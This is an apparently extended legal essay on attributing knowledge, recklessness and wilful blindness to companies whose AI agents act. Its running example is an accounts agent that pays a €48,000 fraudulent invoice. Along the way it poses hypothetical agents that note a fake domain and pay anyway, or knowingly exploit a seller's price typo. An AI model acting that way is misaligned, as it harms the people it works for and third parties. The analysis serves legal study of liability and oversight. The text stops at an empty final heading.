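Some people avoid knowledge on purpose. The US Supreme Court case *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) concerned a company called Pentalpha that had copied a deep fryer made by SEB, a French firm. Pentalpha bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. He missed SEB's patent and wrote that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

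The patent claim required knowledge, and the court held that wilful blindness would do instead. It has two elements:

- The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
- The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning that fact.

A lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose but found that Pentalpha's conduct met the stricter one.

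The second element would be hard to prove against the accounts agent. It didn't query the supplier table, but omitting a query is different from acting to avoid the answer. The log would need to contain more, such as reasoning that a check would flag the account and delay payment, followed by a payment through a route that skips the check.

People can also blind themselves through an agent. If a manager who believed that a supplier's invoices were fake removed the warnings about that supplier from the document index, the agent would find no warnings, and the manager would have taken the deliberate action.

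### Scienter in fraud cases

Scienter is the guilty state of mind that fraud laws require, and its definition varies by law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) concerned the auditors of a small Chicago brokerage whose president had taken customers' money for accounts that did not exist. The customers argued that a proper audit would have uncovered his rule that only he could open his mail, and then the fraud. They accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence", but not of deliberate fraud.

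The court held that to recover damages under the main US provision on securities fraud, the customers had to allege scienter, meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and not just negligence. It left open whether recklessness could be enough, and federal appeals courts have since accepted some form of it. Much like those auditors, an agent that drafts a statement to investors without opening the file that contradicts it may have been careless, but carelessness doesn't amount to scienter.

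Under *Tellabs Inc v Makor Issues Rights Ltd* (2007), the complaint in such a case must also contain facts that make scienter at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. This is a serious obstacle when the best evidence is an agent's log, because the defendant has the log and plaintiffs generally can't demand documents while the court is considering whether to dismiss the case. Without the log, a software mistake will often be the more convincing explanation.

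The False Claims Act, which punishes false bills to the US government, defines knowledge more broadly, covering deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the plaintiffs said that two pharmacy chains had reported their full retail prices as their "usual and customary" prices while offering customers discounts. A lower court had ruled for the chains because the phrase could reasonably have meant the retail price, regardless of what the chains believed it meant.

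The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The test is what the defendant believed, so a company that thought its claim was false cannot defend itself with an interpretation that someone else might honestly have held. The court also held that the relevant belief is the one the defendant had when it submitted the claim. If an agent files claims, the reasoning it writes before filing is therefore much more relevant than an explanation it produces when someone complains.

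### What someone had reason to know

Actual knowledge is what a person was aware of. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing because they had reason to know it, whether or not they did. Constructive knowledge is enough for many civil claims, and negligence similarly considers what a person should have known.

A list of the information the agent could access is a good starting point for establishing constructive knowledge, but a court will also ask whether the agent or its company had a duty to look at that information. The emailed change of bank details is the best argument that they had such a duty.

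### Whether software can have these states of mind

Legal scholars disagree about whether these definitions can apply to an agent. In a 2024 essay, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) explains that the essay identifies two ways for the law to deal with such entities. The law can ascribe an intention to them, or it can hold people to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness.

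A strong argument for the objective standard is that if liability depends on a guilty mind, a company can reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with software that has no mind. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ayres and Balkin's argument that people generally shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with software. A reasonableness test also avoids having to determine what happened inside the model. The court would ask whether a careful accounts department, with that email and that table available, would have paid.

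But this test treats an agent that writes "the domain is fake, pay anyway" the same as one that never notices the domain. Both acted unreasonably, but the first is far more alarming. The test also doesn't fit laws that require actual belief. After *SuperValu*, a court applying the False Claims Act can't simply replace what the defendant believed with what a reasonable person would have believed.

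Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never needed direct access to anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced a written agreement to sell a farm, although the seller said he had been joking. The court relied on how his words and conduct reasonably appeared to the buyer. US statutes on electronic contracts also recognise agreements that software makes without human review. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind it, without giving the agent legal rights or deciding whether it is conscious.

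In an experiment supporting this, researchers had an agent build a small web service and introduced failures such as missing software, blocked network ports and damaged settings files. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal and rarely just repeated a failed command. Courts often infer purpose from this kind of persistence in people.

The experiment is good evidence about purpose, at least for that task, but has little bearing on knowledge. The accounts agent's steady progress towards payment shows that it was trying to pay the invoice, which nobody disputes, but not whether it had registered that the account was false.

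O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and have the law place duties on AI agents directly. They argue that many legal states of mind are functional. An intention, for example, is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about, and software can have one even if it has no feelings. They suggest three kinds of evidence:

- objective signs, such as the agent's inputs and instructions
- the agent's own statements, including its reasoning trace
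- results from research into what happens inside models

A judge or jury would weigh all of these together, much as they may infer a corporation's state of mind from the circumstances of its actions. If no such method works, O'Keefe and colleagues propose asking instead whether a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. This test is close to Ayres and Balkin's position.

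This approach is attractive because courts already infer what people knew from outward signs, and an agent's log could give them better evidence than they usually have. But the details need work. O'Keefe and colleagues offer, as an example, a rule that an AI "knows" any information in its input when it runs. The morning's fraud warning was in the accounts agent's input at 09:10 but probably not at 14:32, so a workable rule would have to specify the input to the call that produced the action. They also advise caution about treating a reasoning trace without guilty thoughts as a sign of innocence, and the experiments with planted hints support that caution.

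Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use the agent's state only as evidence about people. They propose that courts examine three features of a system:

- its goals, as a proxy for intent
- its ability to predict outcomes, as a proxy for foresight
- its safety design, as a proxy for the care that its makers took

Most usefully for an investigator, they argue that a developer can't plausibly call a risk unforeseeable if its system's log contains a warning or a risk score. The log is then evidence of the developer's constructive knowledge, as internal safety studies are in cases about dangerous products.

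The third feature is assessed with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, which requires a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*. Suppose one in 200 emails giving new bank details for a supplier is fraudulent, the typical loss is €48,000, and phoning the supplier to check costs €15 in staff time. Then *P* × *L* is €240, which is more than €15, so the company was careless not to require the call.

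Mukherjee and Chang also attribute the knowledge in a model's training data to its developer. This seems too broad. The data includes warnings about almost every danger that anyone has written about, so the developer would have constructive knowledge of all those dangers. Mukherjee and Chang accept that courts would have to work out the limits.

None of these proposals would let the company avoid responsibility by blaming its software. They differ mainly on whether it matters that the agent itself recognised the fraud. Where a law requires knowledge, it should matter. Otherwise, a company whose agent identified the fake domain and paid anyway would be in the same position as one whose agent had no evidence of fraud.

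### A test for what an agent knows

An older proposal deals with knowledge alone. Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, asked when an artificial agent can be said to know something. They developed their answer in a 2011 book, which Chopra, in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, summarises. An agent knows a proposition if and only if it meets four conditions:

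1. The proposition is true.
2. The agent has ready access to the information.
3. The agent can use the information to do its job.
4. The agent got access to the information through a reliable process.

The second condition, ready access, comes from an everyday example. A passer-by asks whether you know the time, and you say yes while reaching for your phone. You didn't have the answer in your head, but you could get it so easily that "yes" was a natural reply. Ready access depends on where the information is physically stored and how much computation it takes to find or derive it.

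Chopra illustrates the whole test with Amazon's website. The website knows a customer's address if the address is correct, its software can look the address up easily and use it to deliver books, and the form that collected it worked properly. This fourth condition excludes an address that entered the database by accident.

The table applies the test to the accounts agent. The email has two rows because it gave the agent one true statement and one false one.

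| Item and proposition | Chopra and White's conditions | Actual knowledge at 14:32 | Constructive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. An email asked for payment to a new account | All met | Yes | Not needed |
| A. The supplier had moved to that account | Fails the first, because it was false | No, at most a false belief | No, but the sender's address was a reason to doubt it |
| B. Someone was sending fake supplier emails | Second doubtful, because the summary dropped the warning | No, unless the warning survived elsewhere | Arguable, because the agent had received the warning that morning |
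| C. What the fraud notice said | Second doubtful, because the notice ranked 14th | No | Arguable, depending on how easily an ordinary search finds it |
| D. The supplier table listed a different account | All met, on a generous reading of ready access | No, because the agent never looked | Yes, and this is the strongest case |
| E. What the security officer's note said | Fails the second | No | Not for the agent |
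| F. The company banned such payments | Fails the first on 3 March | No | No |
| G. Changed bank details often signal fraud | Second and third depend on the prompt | Unproven | Yes, as common knowledge in accounts work |

The agent could have retrieved the old account number with one query, much as a person can check the time on a phone, so Chopra and White's conditions would allow someone to say that it knew the number. But the agent was never aware of the number, so it lacked actual knowledge under the Model Penal Code. Chopra and White's test is therefore a better guide to constructive knowledge, and a prosecutor who used it to prove actual knowledge would be claiming too much.

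The morning's warning is a harder case. The agent could probably have reopened the email, but after 13:00 its context may have contained no sign that the email existed. If so, the warning was hardly ready to hand, because the agent had no reason to look for it.

### One line in a very long context

If the fraud warning had been in the 14:32 context as one line on page 180 of an attached supplier manual, the agent would have known it under the example rule from O'Keefe and colleagues, because the line was part of the input. A human clerk with the manual open on the desk might never have read that page. A court could still decide that the clerk should have read it, but that would be constructive rather than actual knowledge.

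The company could test whether the agent meets Chopra and White's second condition by giving the same model the same context 50 times and asking a question that only this line answers. The line was readily accessible if the model answers correctly 49 times, but barely accessible if it does so only ten times, even though it received every word.

A high score would not prove that the model actually knew of the warning, because the question directs it to the line containing the warning. To prove actual knowledge, an investigator would need some sign that the warning affected the original run, such as a step that only the warning could explain.

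### A false statement that the agent believed

The agent acted on the email's claim that the supplier had changed banks. Nobody can know something false, so the claim doesn't count as knowledge under Chopra and White's test. Similarly, the Model Penal Code treats a mistake of fact as a defence if it rules out the state of mind that an offence requires. An agent that took the change to be genuine didn't know that the account was a fraudster's.

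The company could still be negligent, because a careful clerk might not have made the mistake. The mistake might not rule out recklessness either. If the agent had noted that the sender's address was odd and then accepted the claim without checking, it would have carried on despite a risk it had noticed.

Chopra and White's fourth condition fits recklessness poorly. Suppose the 13:00 summary had contained a made-up warning that the day's supplier emails were suspicious. The warning would be true only by luck, so on their test the agent wouldn't know that the emails were suspicious. A court considering recklessness would probably care much less about where the warning came from, because an agent that went ahead anyway would still have disregarded a risk it had been warned about.

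### Knowledge that depends on the question

A model might not use what it learned about fraud in training unless prompted, just as a clerk who took a course on payment fraud last year may not think of it on a busy afternoon. Under the Model Penal Code, the clerk would not be reckless, because recklessness requires conscious disregard of the risk, but might well be negligent.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI might also count as knowing information repeated frequently in its training data. Taken literally, this would mean that the agent knew nearly every commonplace fact at every moment, which would make it hard to distinguish an agent that ignored a danger from one that never considered it.

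It would be more informative to measure how much prompting the model needs to raise the possibility of fraud. Suppose the company runs the 14:32 context 50 times with its original instructions, and the model mentions possible fraud in three runs. The company then adds the sentence "Look for signs of fraud before paying" to the instructions, and the model mentions it in 45 of 50 runs. These results would be strong evidence of negligence by whoever wrote the instructions, because the burden in Hand's formula would be adding a single sentence. They wouldn't show that the agent was thinking of fraud on 3 March.

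### Evidence that would move a court

| Standard | Strongest evidence for it | Strongest evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Instructions to pay the fraudster, or repeated attempts to get round controls in order to reach that account | An ordinary instruction to pay invoices on time |
| Actual knowledge | Reasoning before the payment that identifies the account as false | A complete request with no sign of fraud in it |
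| Wilful blindness | A stated expectation of a bad answer, followed by a step to avoid getting it | An attempt to check that failed because a tool broke |
| Recklessness | Reasoning that mentions the risk, followed by payment without a check | A reasonable check that found nothing |
| Negligence or constructive knowledge | The supplier table as it stood at 14:32, and a query log with no query in it | Evidence that careful staff with the same information also paid |

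The burden of proof affects how much of this evidence a party needs. In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that a fact is more likely than not, and a clear remark in the reasoning trace could be enough. A prosecutor has to prove the fact beyond reasonable doubt, so the defence could argue that any missing part of the context leaves room for doubt.

For a charge against a person, earlier incidents may matter more than the agent's reasoning when it made the decision. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, discusses *People v. Knoller*, in which a woman's dogs killed a neighbour. In about 30 earlier incidents, the dogs had threatened people and other dogs or been out of control. The prosecution didn't have to prove anything about the dogs' state of mind. The incidents and the warnings the woman had received helped to show that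 she was aware of the danger. A manager who had seen 30 reports of an agent paying unverified accounts and left it running would be in a similar position in a case that required proof of recklessness.

Without such a history, prosecutors have been reluctant to charge a system's makers. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Even evidence of earlier warnings may not be enough to convict. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fire in a Pinto, although prosecutors argued that its executives had known about the fuel tank's design flaw.

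Recent lawsuits over chatbots also focus on what companies knew. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful death case that Gervais and Nay discuss, the plaintiff's argument is based on the company's design choices and the harm they could foreseeably cause. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who sued in August 2025 after a teenager's suicide, rely more directly on a system's records. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content, and that the company therefore had the information it needed to recognise the danger. This use of logs is close to what Mukherjee and Chang propose, and it doesn't require a court to decide whether the chatbot itself knew anything.

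## Whose knowledge counts in law, and at what time

A company knows things only through its people and its records, so a court that asks what a company knew must decide whose knowledge counts as the company's, and at what time. On 3 March the security officer knew about suspicious supplier emails, but the accounts agent did not. By 5 March the finance director knew that the €48,000 had been misdirected, but it was too late to stop the payment.

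### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading decision on what a company knows when its software makes a contract with nobody watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of the market-making trades on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. This arrangement failed in stages in April 2017.

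1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing orders. The alert for this kind of failure was switched off.
2. Over the next six days, the remaining orders on the exchange ran out.
3. Around midnight on 19 April, the shortage of orders led the exchange's software to calculate that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best price on offer.
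4. The trading firm B2C2 had software that normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. With too few orders to work from, it used a fallback price that its author, the director Maxime Boonen, had typed in months earlier. This was 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the going rate was about 0.04.
5. The exchange matched the two sides. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received about 12.

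At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms said a completed order was irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows of the mistake. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Either way, the court had to decide what B2C2 knew at midnight, when nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades.

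### The programmer's knowledge, up to the contract

Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's knowledge because B2C2's software was deterministic, which they defined as always producing the same output from the same input. The software did what Boonen had programmed it to do and could not develop its own responses, so the judges traced a trade back to the person who had chosen the rule behind it.

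The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the software. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the appeal judges extended the relevant period to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, a programmer who learned of a mistake after writing the code could leave the program running and profit from the mistake. The judges also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program during that period.

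The majority said that the programmer needs to know only the type of mistake, in reply to the objection that no programmer can foresee a particular mistake by a stranger. The court should ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of the mistake.

Boonen had neither the knowledge nor the intention. He had added the fallback price to keep the software from stalling when orders ran out and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. He had lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. His email came too late to count as knowledge at the time of the contract. The majority thought that, if anything, it helped him, because a man who had planned to exploit such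 a breakdown would hardly have reported it.

The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, although it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

### The dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the majority was asking about the wrong moment. Under the majority's approach, Quoine could win only if Boonen had foreseen these particular trades, which was impossible, or had believed in advance that every trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. Neither condition depends on the state of the market on the night.

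Mance proposed asking what any reasonable trader would have thought, knowing the circumstances in which the trades took place. He thought such a trader would plainly have recognised a breakdown, since Boonen himself did as soon as he saw the results. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, but only under the flexible rules of equity, so that a court could refuse if an innocent third party had since bought the bitcoin.

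The majority considered this kind of test artificial. Both sides had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review each contract before it was made. If a court gave them that chance afterwards, traders could not rely on a completed order.

The underlying disagreement is about how much risk people accept when they let software make their contracts. In *Making Mistakes with Machines*, Dhanoa (2021) agrees with the result but argues that the Singapore courts were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge and intentions. Dhanoa suggests first asking, as American contract law does, whether the party had assumed the risk of what its program might do. It would be sensible to ask this about an AI agent too, especially if the company's contracts say who bears the loss when the agent errs.

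### When a language model chooses the act

Suppose a purchasing agent reads at 14:20 that a machine part costs €4,800. At 14:32 a seller offers it the same part for €48. The agent writes, "This must be a typo. Order before they correct it", and accepts.

If a human buyer had done this, the seller would have a strong case that the contract was void. But the people who built and set up the agent had never heard of this seller, so a court that considered only their knowledge would find that the buyer knew nothing. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two legal scholars whom the majority quoted, had warned that automated trading could put companies beyond the reach of the law on mistake. The majority responded by looking at the programmer's knowledge, which works only if the programmer made the relevant choice.

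Boonen typed the number 10, so someone could ask him why. The accounts agent's company told the agent to pay invoices and gave it a payment tool, but nobody there wrote a rule telling it which account to pay. The model chose the account from an email it had read two minutes earlier. Tracing the payment back to the programmer doesn't explain that choice, because the programmer never saw the email.

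Making the model repeatable would not solve this. With a fixed seed and a mode that removes rounding differences, a language model can always give the same output for the same input, which meets the first half of the court's definition. But it still would not carry out a decision that a person had made in advance, and the majority's reasoning depends much more on that prior human decision than on repeatability.

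The trial judge wrote that the law would need to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". Some of the majority's reasoning would still apply to such a system. The people who run an agent can know that it tends to accept emailed bank details without checking them, even if they never see a particular email. If someone warned them of this on 1 March and they left the agent running, that warning falls within the court's period. For the purchasing agent, a court would have to go further and either count the text in the agent's context as the buyer's knowledge or adopt something like Mance's test.

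### Imputation from an agent to a company

The law usually attributes knowledge to a company through its agents, which in this branch of law means people who act for it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, imputes a fact to the company if an agent knows it or has reason to know it and the fact is material to the agent's duties. If a clerk who handles supplier payments learns that an account is fake, the law treats the company as knowing it too, even if the clerk tells nobody.

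The *Restatement* says that a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be an agent in the legal sense. On that view, the accounts agent's context is a record in the company's possession, and there is no one whose knowledge can be imputed to the company. A court could extend the imputation rule to programs by analogy, as Chopra and White proposed in 2005, so that automating its payments would not reduce what a company is held to know about them.

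Imputation depends on what the agent knew when it acted. The US Supreme Court held in *The Distilled Spirits* (1870) that the principal is also bound by what the agent learned earlier, if it was still present in the agent's mind. A court would readily infer that a human clerk who read a fraud warning at 09:10 still remembered it at 14:32. With the accounts agent, the log may prove that the 13:00 summary had removed the warning. If the court applied the old rule literally, the company would benefit from having chosen software that discards information within hours. A court could avoid that result by treating the company as knowing of the warning from the moment its system received it.

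### The directing mind

English law has often used a narrower test, especially for crimes. It counts only the knowledge of the company's "directing mind and will", usually its directors and most senior managers. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the reduced packets had run out, and the shop's manager had failed to check. The House of Lords held that the manager, one of hundreds, was not Tesco's directing mind, and Tesco escaped conviction.

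An accounts agent has less authority than that manager, so its context would not count. The useful evidence would be what senior people knew when they approved the agent and what anyone told them later, more than what happened at the time of the payment. The test also favours large companies, because their directors are further from the work. A 2023 British statute partly addressed this by making companies liable for economic crimes that senior managers commit while acting within their authority.

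The Privy Council took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995). Two investment managers had used their company's funds to buy shares without making a disclosure that the law required. The judges asked whose knowledge this rule was meant to cover, and counted the knowledge of the people with authority to buy the shares. If only the board's knowledge had counted, a company could have avoided the duty by leaving its board uninformed. When software has the authority to buy or pay, the same reasoning gives a court good reason to consider what the software had in its context when it acted. I know of no simple way to reconcile *Meridian* with *Tesco*, and courts have tended to choose between the two case by case.

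### Adding employees' knowledge together

Sometimes no single person knows enough. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer, James McDonough, made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 each, every time by giving one teller several cheques for less than $10,000 apiece. The bank had to report any cash withdrawal above $10,000 within 15 days, and it had reported none of these.

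The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The First Circuit upheld this instruction as "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide work and information into small pieces.

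The case is weaker support for collective knowledge than it may appear, because the jury could have convicted without combining what different employees knew. A teller testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable and had learned this from a head teller. The bank had also sent its head tellers a memo that covered multiple transactions. Pooled knowledge alone was not enough to convict, because the crime required wilfulness. The prosecution had to show that an employee deliberately failed to file the reports or that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

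The D.C. Circuit rejected the theory for claims under the False Claims Act in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company, SAIC, advised the US nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive material and allegedly concealed that it also worked for businesses with an interest in the outcome. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all of SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The appeal judges held that this let plaintiffs prove a guilty state of mind by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who might never have met. Congress had wanted to punish companies that avoid the truth and had imposed only a limited duty to inquire. The judges sent the claim back for a new trial.

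I find the D.C. Circuit's position more convincing for fraud, because the law punishes deceit and a company with poor internal communication may have deceived nobody. The First Circuit's position makes more sense for a reporting duty, since a bank could otherwise avoid the duty by training each teller in only part of it.

Such a pool could include the contexts of an AI agent and its sub-agents. If one sub-agent had read the fraud notice and another had the supplier's old account number, a court that followed the First Circuit might combine the two pieces of information. The D.C. Circuit would look for a person who knew, was deliberately ignorant or recklessly disregarded the truth. An agent's log could help show what that person received, but the court would still need to find a person who met that standard.

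In both cases the relevant time is when the offence occurred, meaning when the report was missed or the false claim was made. However, the First Circuit let the jury consider what the bank did afterwards. Investigators told the bank in August 1984 that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, but it filed nothing until a grand jury subpoena arrived in May 1985. The delay could suggest that the bank had been indifferent all along. This is compatible with the treatment of Boonen's email, because a company's reaction to later information can be evidence of what it knew or cared about before, even though the information itself cannot count as earlier knowledge. If the accounts agent's company had learned of the fraud on 5 March and let the agent keep paying new accounts for a month, a court could draw a similar inference.

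### Knowledge in the system

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant has proposed finding a company's state of mind in its systems of conduct, policies and working practices, without first looking for a person who had it. Under this approach, called systems intentionality, a system organised so that it predictably produces a result is evidence that the company intended that result or knew it was likely.

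The High Court of Australia considered such a system in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A college used outside recruiters to enrol students, who took out government loans to pay for their courses. The college had a procedure for calling new students to check that they really wanted to enrol, and another for withdrawing those who never took part. It dropped both safeguards although it knew of the risk that recruiters would mislead people. The court held that the college had acted unconscionably, and some judges drew on Bant's work.

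This approach suits AI agents better than the others, because an agent's instructions, tools, permissions and summariser are all part of a system the company chose. The context for one payment would count mainly as an example of how the system works. If the log showed that the agent had paid 40 changed accounts without ever querying the supplier table, that pattern would reveal much more than the payment of 3 March.

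The relevant period runs from the system's design to the act, and any warnings during that period carry particular weight. A company that removed an account check in January to speed up payments would be in a much worse position than one that never thought of adding the check. The weakness of this approach is that carelessness can also produce a bad system. If courts inferred knowledge from every foreseeable result, they would erase the difference between knowledge and negligence, so they should look for a deliberate change or an ignored warning.

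### The notice, the old account number and the officer's note

The table applies these routes to three items that never reached the accounts agent's context. The disputed fact is that the new account did not belong to the supplier.

| Route | C. Fraud notice, ranked 14th | D. Old account number, never queried | E. Officer's note, closed to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | The company knows of the scam if the notice's author handled fraud as part of the job | The company knows the old number through the staff who recorded it | The company has the officer's suspicion, whatever the agent could open |
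| Directing mind | Counts only if a senior person had read it | Very unlikely to count | Counts only if the officer is senior enough |
| Collective knowledge | Adds a warning to the pool | Adds the mismatch with the email | Adds a suspicion about supplier emails |
| Systems intentionality | Depends on why searches stopped at ten results | Strongest if the company had removed an account check | Depends on why the company kept warnings away from the agent that paid suppliers |

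The officer's note gains the most importance. The agent could not read it, but under ordinary imputation it may be the best evidence against the company, because investigating such emails was the officer's job. Still, the officer knew only that some supplier emails looked suspicious, which falls well short of knowing that this account was false.

The old number has a similar limit. Combined with the email, it proves only that the bank details had changed, which also happens when a supplier legitimately changes banks. Even all three items together would show only that the company had strong reasons to check. A First Circuit jury might call that knowledge, while the D.C. Circuit would probably call it negligence unless one person had put the pieces together or avoided doing so.

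### A score for what a company could find out

These routes don't set a standard for how easy a fact must be to find before a company should have known it. In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Perrier (2025) proposes a way to measure that ease. Perrier treats a company's databases, search tools and models as part of its mind, and scores each procedure that could establish a fact by how quickly and reliably it works.

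Let *r* be the chance of an error in the search, *g* the chance that a model misstates what the search found, and *v* the chance of an error in the final check. If these errors are independent, the total error is

*ε* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*)

Let *T* be the expected cost of the procedure, such as the time it takes, and *τ* a reference time that suits the situation. The score is

*s* = (1 − *ε*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

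The company's score for the fact is the highest score of any procedure available to it. If that score reaches a threshold *θ*, the company counts as knowing the fact.

If a search takes 2 seconds, the reference time is 60 seconds, and the stages have error rates of 10%, 5% and 2%, the chance that every stage works is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.838. Dividing this by 1 + 2/60 gives a score of about 0.81. With the same error rates, a 30-day archive search by staff would score about 0.00002.

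Perrier uses the score to distinguish the legal standards. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a procedure that had passed a strict test of reliability. It has constructive knowledge if it failed to use an available procedure that was good enough. Wilful blindness requires that the company deliberately avoided a cheap and reliable procedure, and recklessness can mean relying on a procedure it knew to be poor.

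The idea behind the score is sound, because a company that could have found a fact in two seconds has a weaker excuse for not knowing it than one that needed a month. But the numbers are less objective than they look, because someone has to choose the reference time.

| Reference time | Score of the 2-second search | Score of the 30-day search |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.81 | 0.00002 |
| 1 day | 0.84 | 0.03 |
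| 30 days | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.77 |

With a threshold of 0.75 and a reference time of a year, the company would "know" everything in its archive. The threshold matters just as much, since the fast search meets a threshold of 0.80 with any of these reference times but never meets 0.85, because its errors alone keep the score below 0.84. Opposing lawyers would each choose the values that suited them. Perrier leaves the task of basing the thresholds on regulators' guidance and enforcement practice to future research, and has so far tested the method only in a toy simulation with two invented companies, 62 documents and four questions.

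The accounts agent shows a deeper problem, which is that the score measures what a company could know. Querying the supplier table might take one second with a 1% error rate, which gives the old account number a score of 0.97. That seems right, since the email gave the agent an obvious reason to check. But any other number in the table would score just as high, even on a day when nobody had a reason to look at it.

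The fraud notice, which the agent's own search missed, raises a different difficulty. Perrier's method uses the best available procedure, so it would replace the agent's search with a better-worded one with a score of 0.81, even if only someone who had already read the notice would think of that wording.

The score for the officer's note depends on which procedures count as available. An administrator who can search every folder might find the note in two seconds, which would score 0.81. Phoning the officer would take five minutes and score only 0.17, even with no errors. The agent could do neither if it had no access to the folder and no telephone. We therefore can't infer anything about the agent from a high score for the company, and the company may have had good reasons to keep the folder closed.

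A court could still use Perrier's method as a checklist. Both sides would have to state what procedure was available at 14:32, how long it took and how often it failed. The court could then decide for itself whether someone should have used it. The procedure has to rely on tools available on 3 March, not on a search system that the company installed a week later.

### When a company's own software raises the alarm

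Many companies run software that flags suspicious payments, dangerous products or users in distress. A flag is stronger evidence of knowledge than a search that nobody made, because the system produced the warning before the harm. Perrier describes a medical device maker whose validated monitoring reports a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the permitted level. Perrier would say that the company has actual knowledge of a possible defect, and that ignoring it would be reckless.

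The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* make a related argument about the 377 flagged messages. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation software rated 181 of them more than 50% likely to contain self-harm content and 23 more than 90% likely, and the flags became more frequent over several months. In October 2025 the plaintiffs amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct, which makes the company's state of mind more important. OpenAI denied liability in its answer that November and said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager more than 100 times to seek help. At that point, no court had decided whether the flags amounted to knowledge.

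To prove negligence, the plaintiffs need to show only that OpenAI should have recognised the danger, and timestamped flags from its own software are strong evidence of that, whether or not an employee read them. For a claim that requires actual knowledge, a court that followed the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would ask which employee saw the flags or arranged not to see them. A court that looked for knowledge in the system would ask what OpenAI designed the flags to do and whether it knew that nobody was acting on them.

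Under every approach, an investigator also needs the software's record of past errors, because a company learns very little from one more flag if 95 of every 100 flags are false alarms.

The same question could arise over the €48,000. Suppose that at 14:28 the company's mail filter had rated the supplier's email 93% likely to be fraudulent, but the mail tool had removed the rating before the agent read the message. The company's system would have recorded a warning four minutes before the payment, but the agent's context would not have contained it.

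## Hindsight bias in reviewing an agent's decision

Everyone who reviews the payment of 3 March knows that the €48,000 went to a fraudster, which the agent did not know when it paid. Knowing the outcome can make a 93% fraud rating, or a warning from that morning, look decisive.

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias as the tendency to think, after an event, that it was easier to predict than it seemed beforehand. The paper notes that in many countries a court may judge a defendant only on what they could reasonably have known at the time, so the bias bears directly on constructive knowledge. It is sensible to use the outcome when redesigning the agent, but a mistake to use it when grading the old decision.

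### How knowing the result changes the odds

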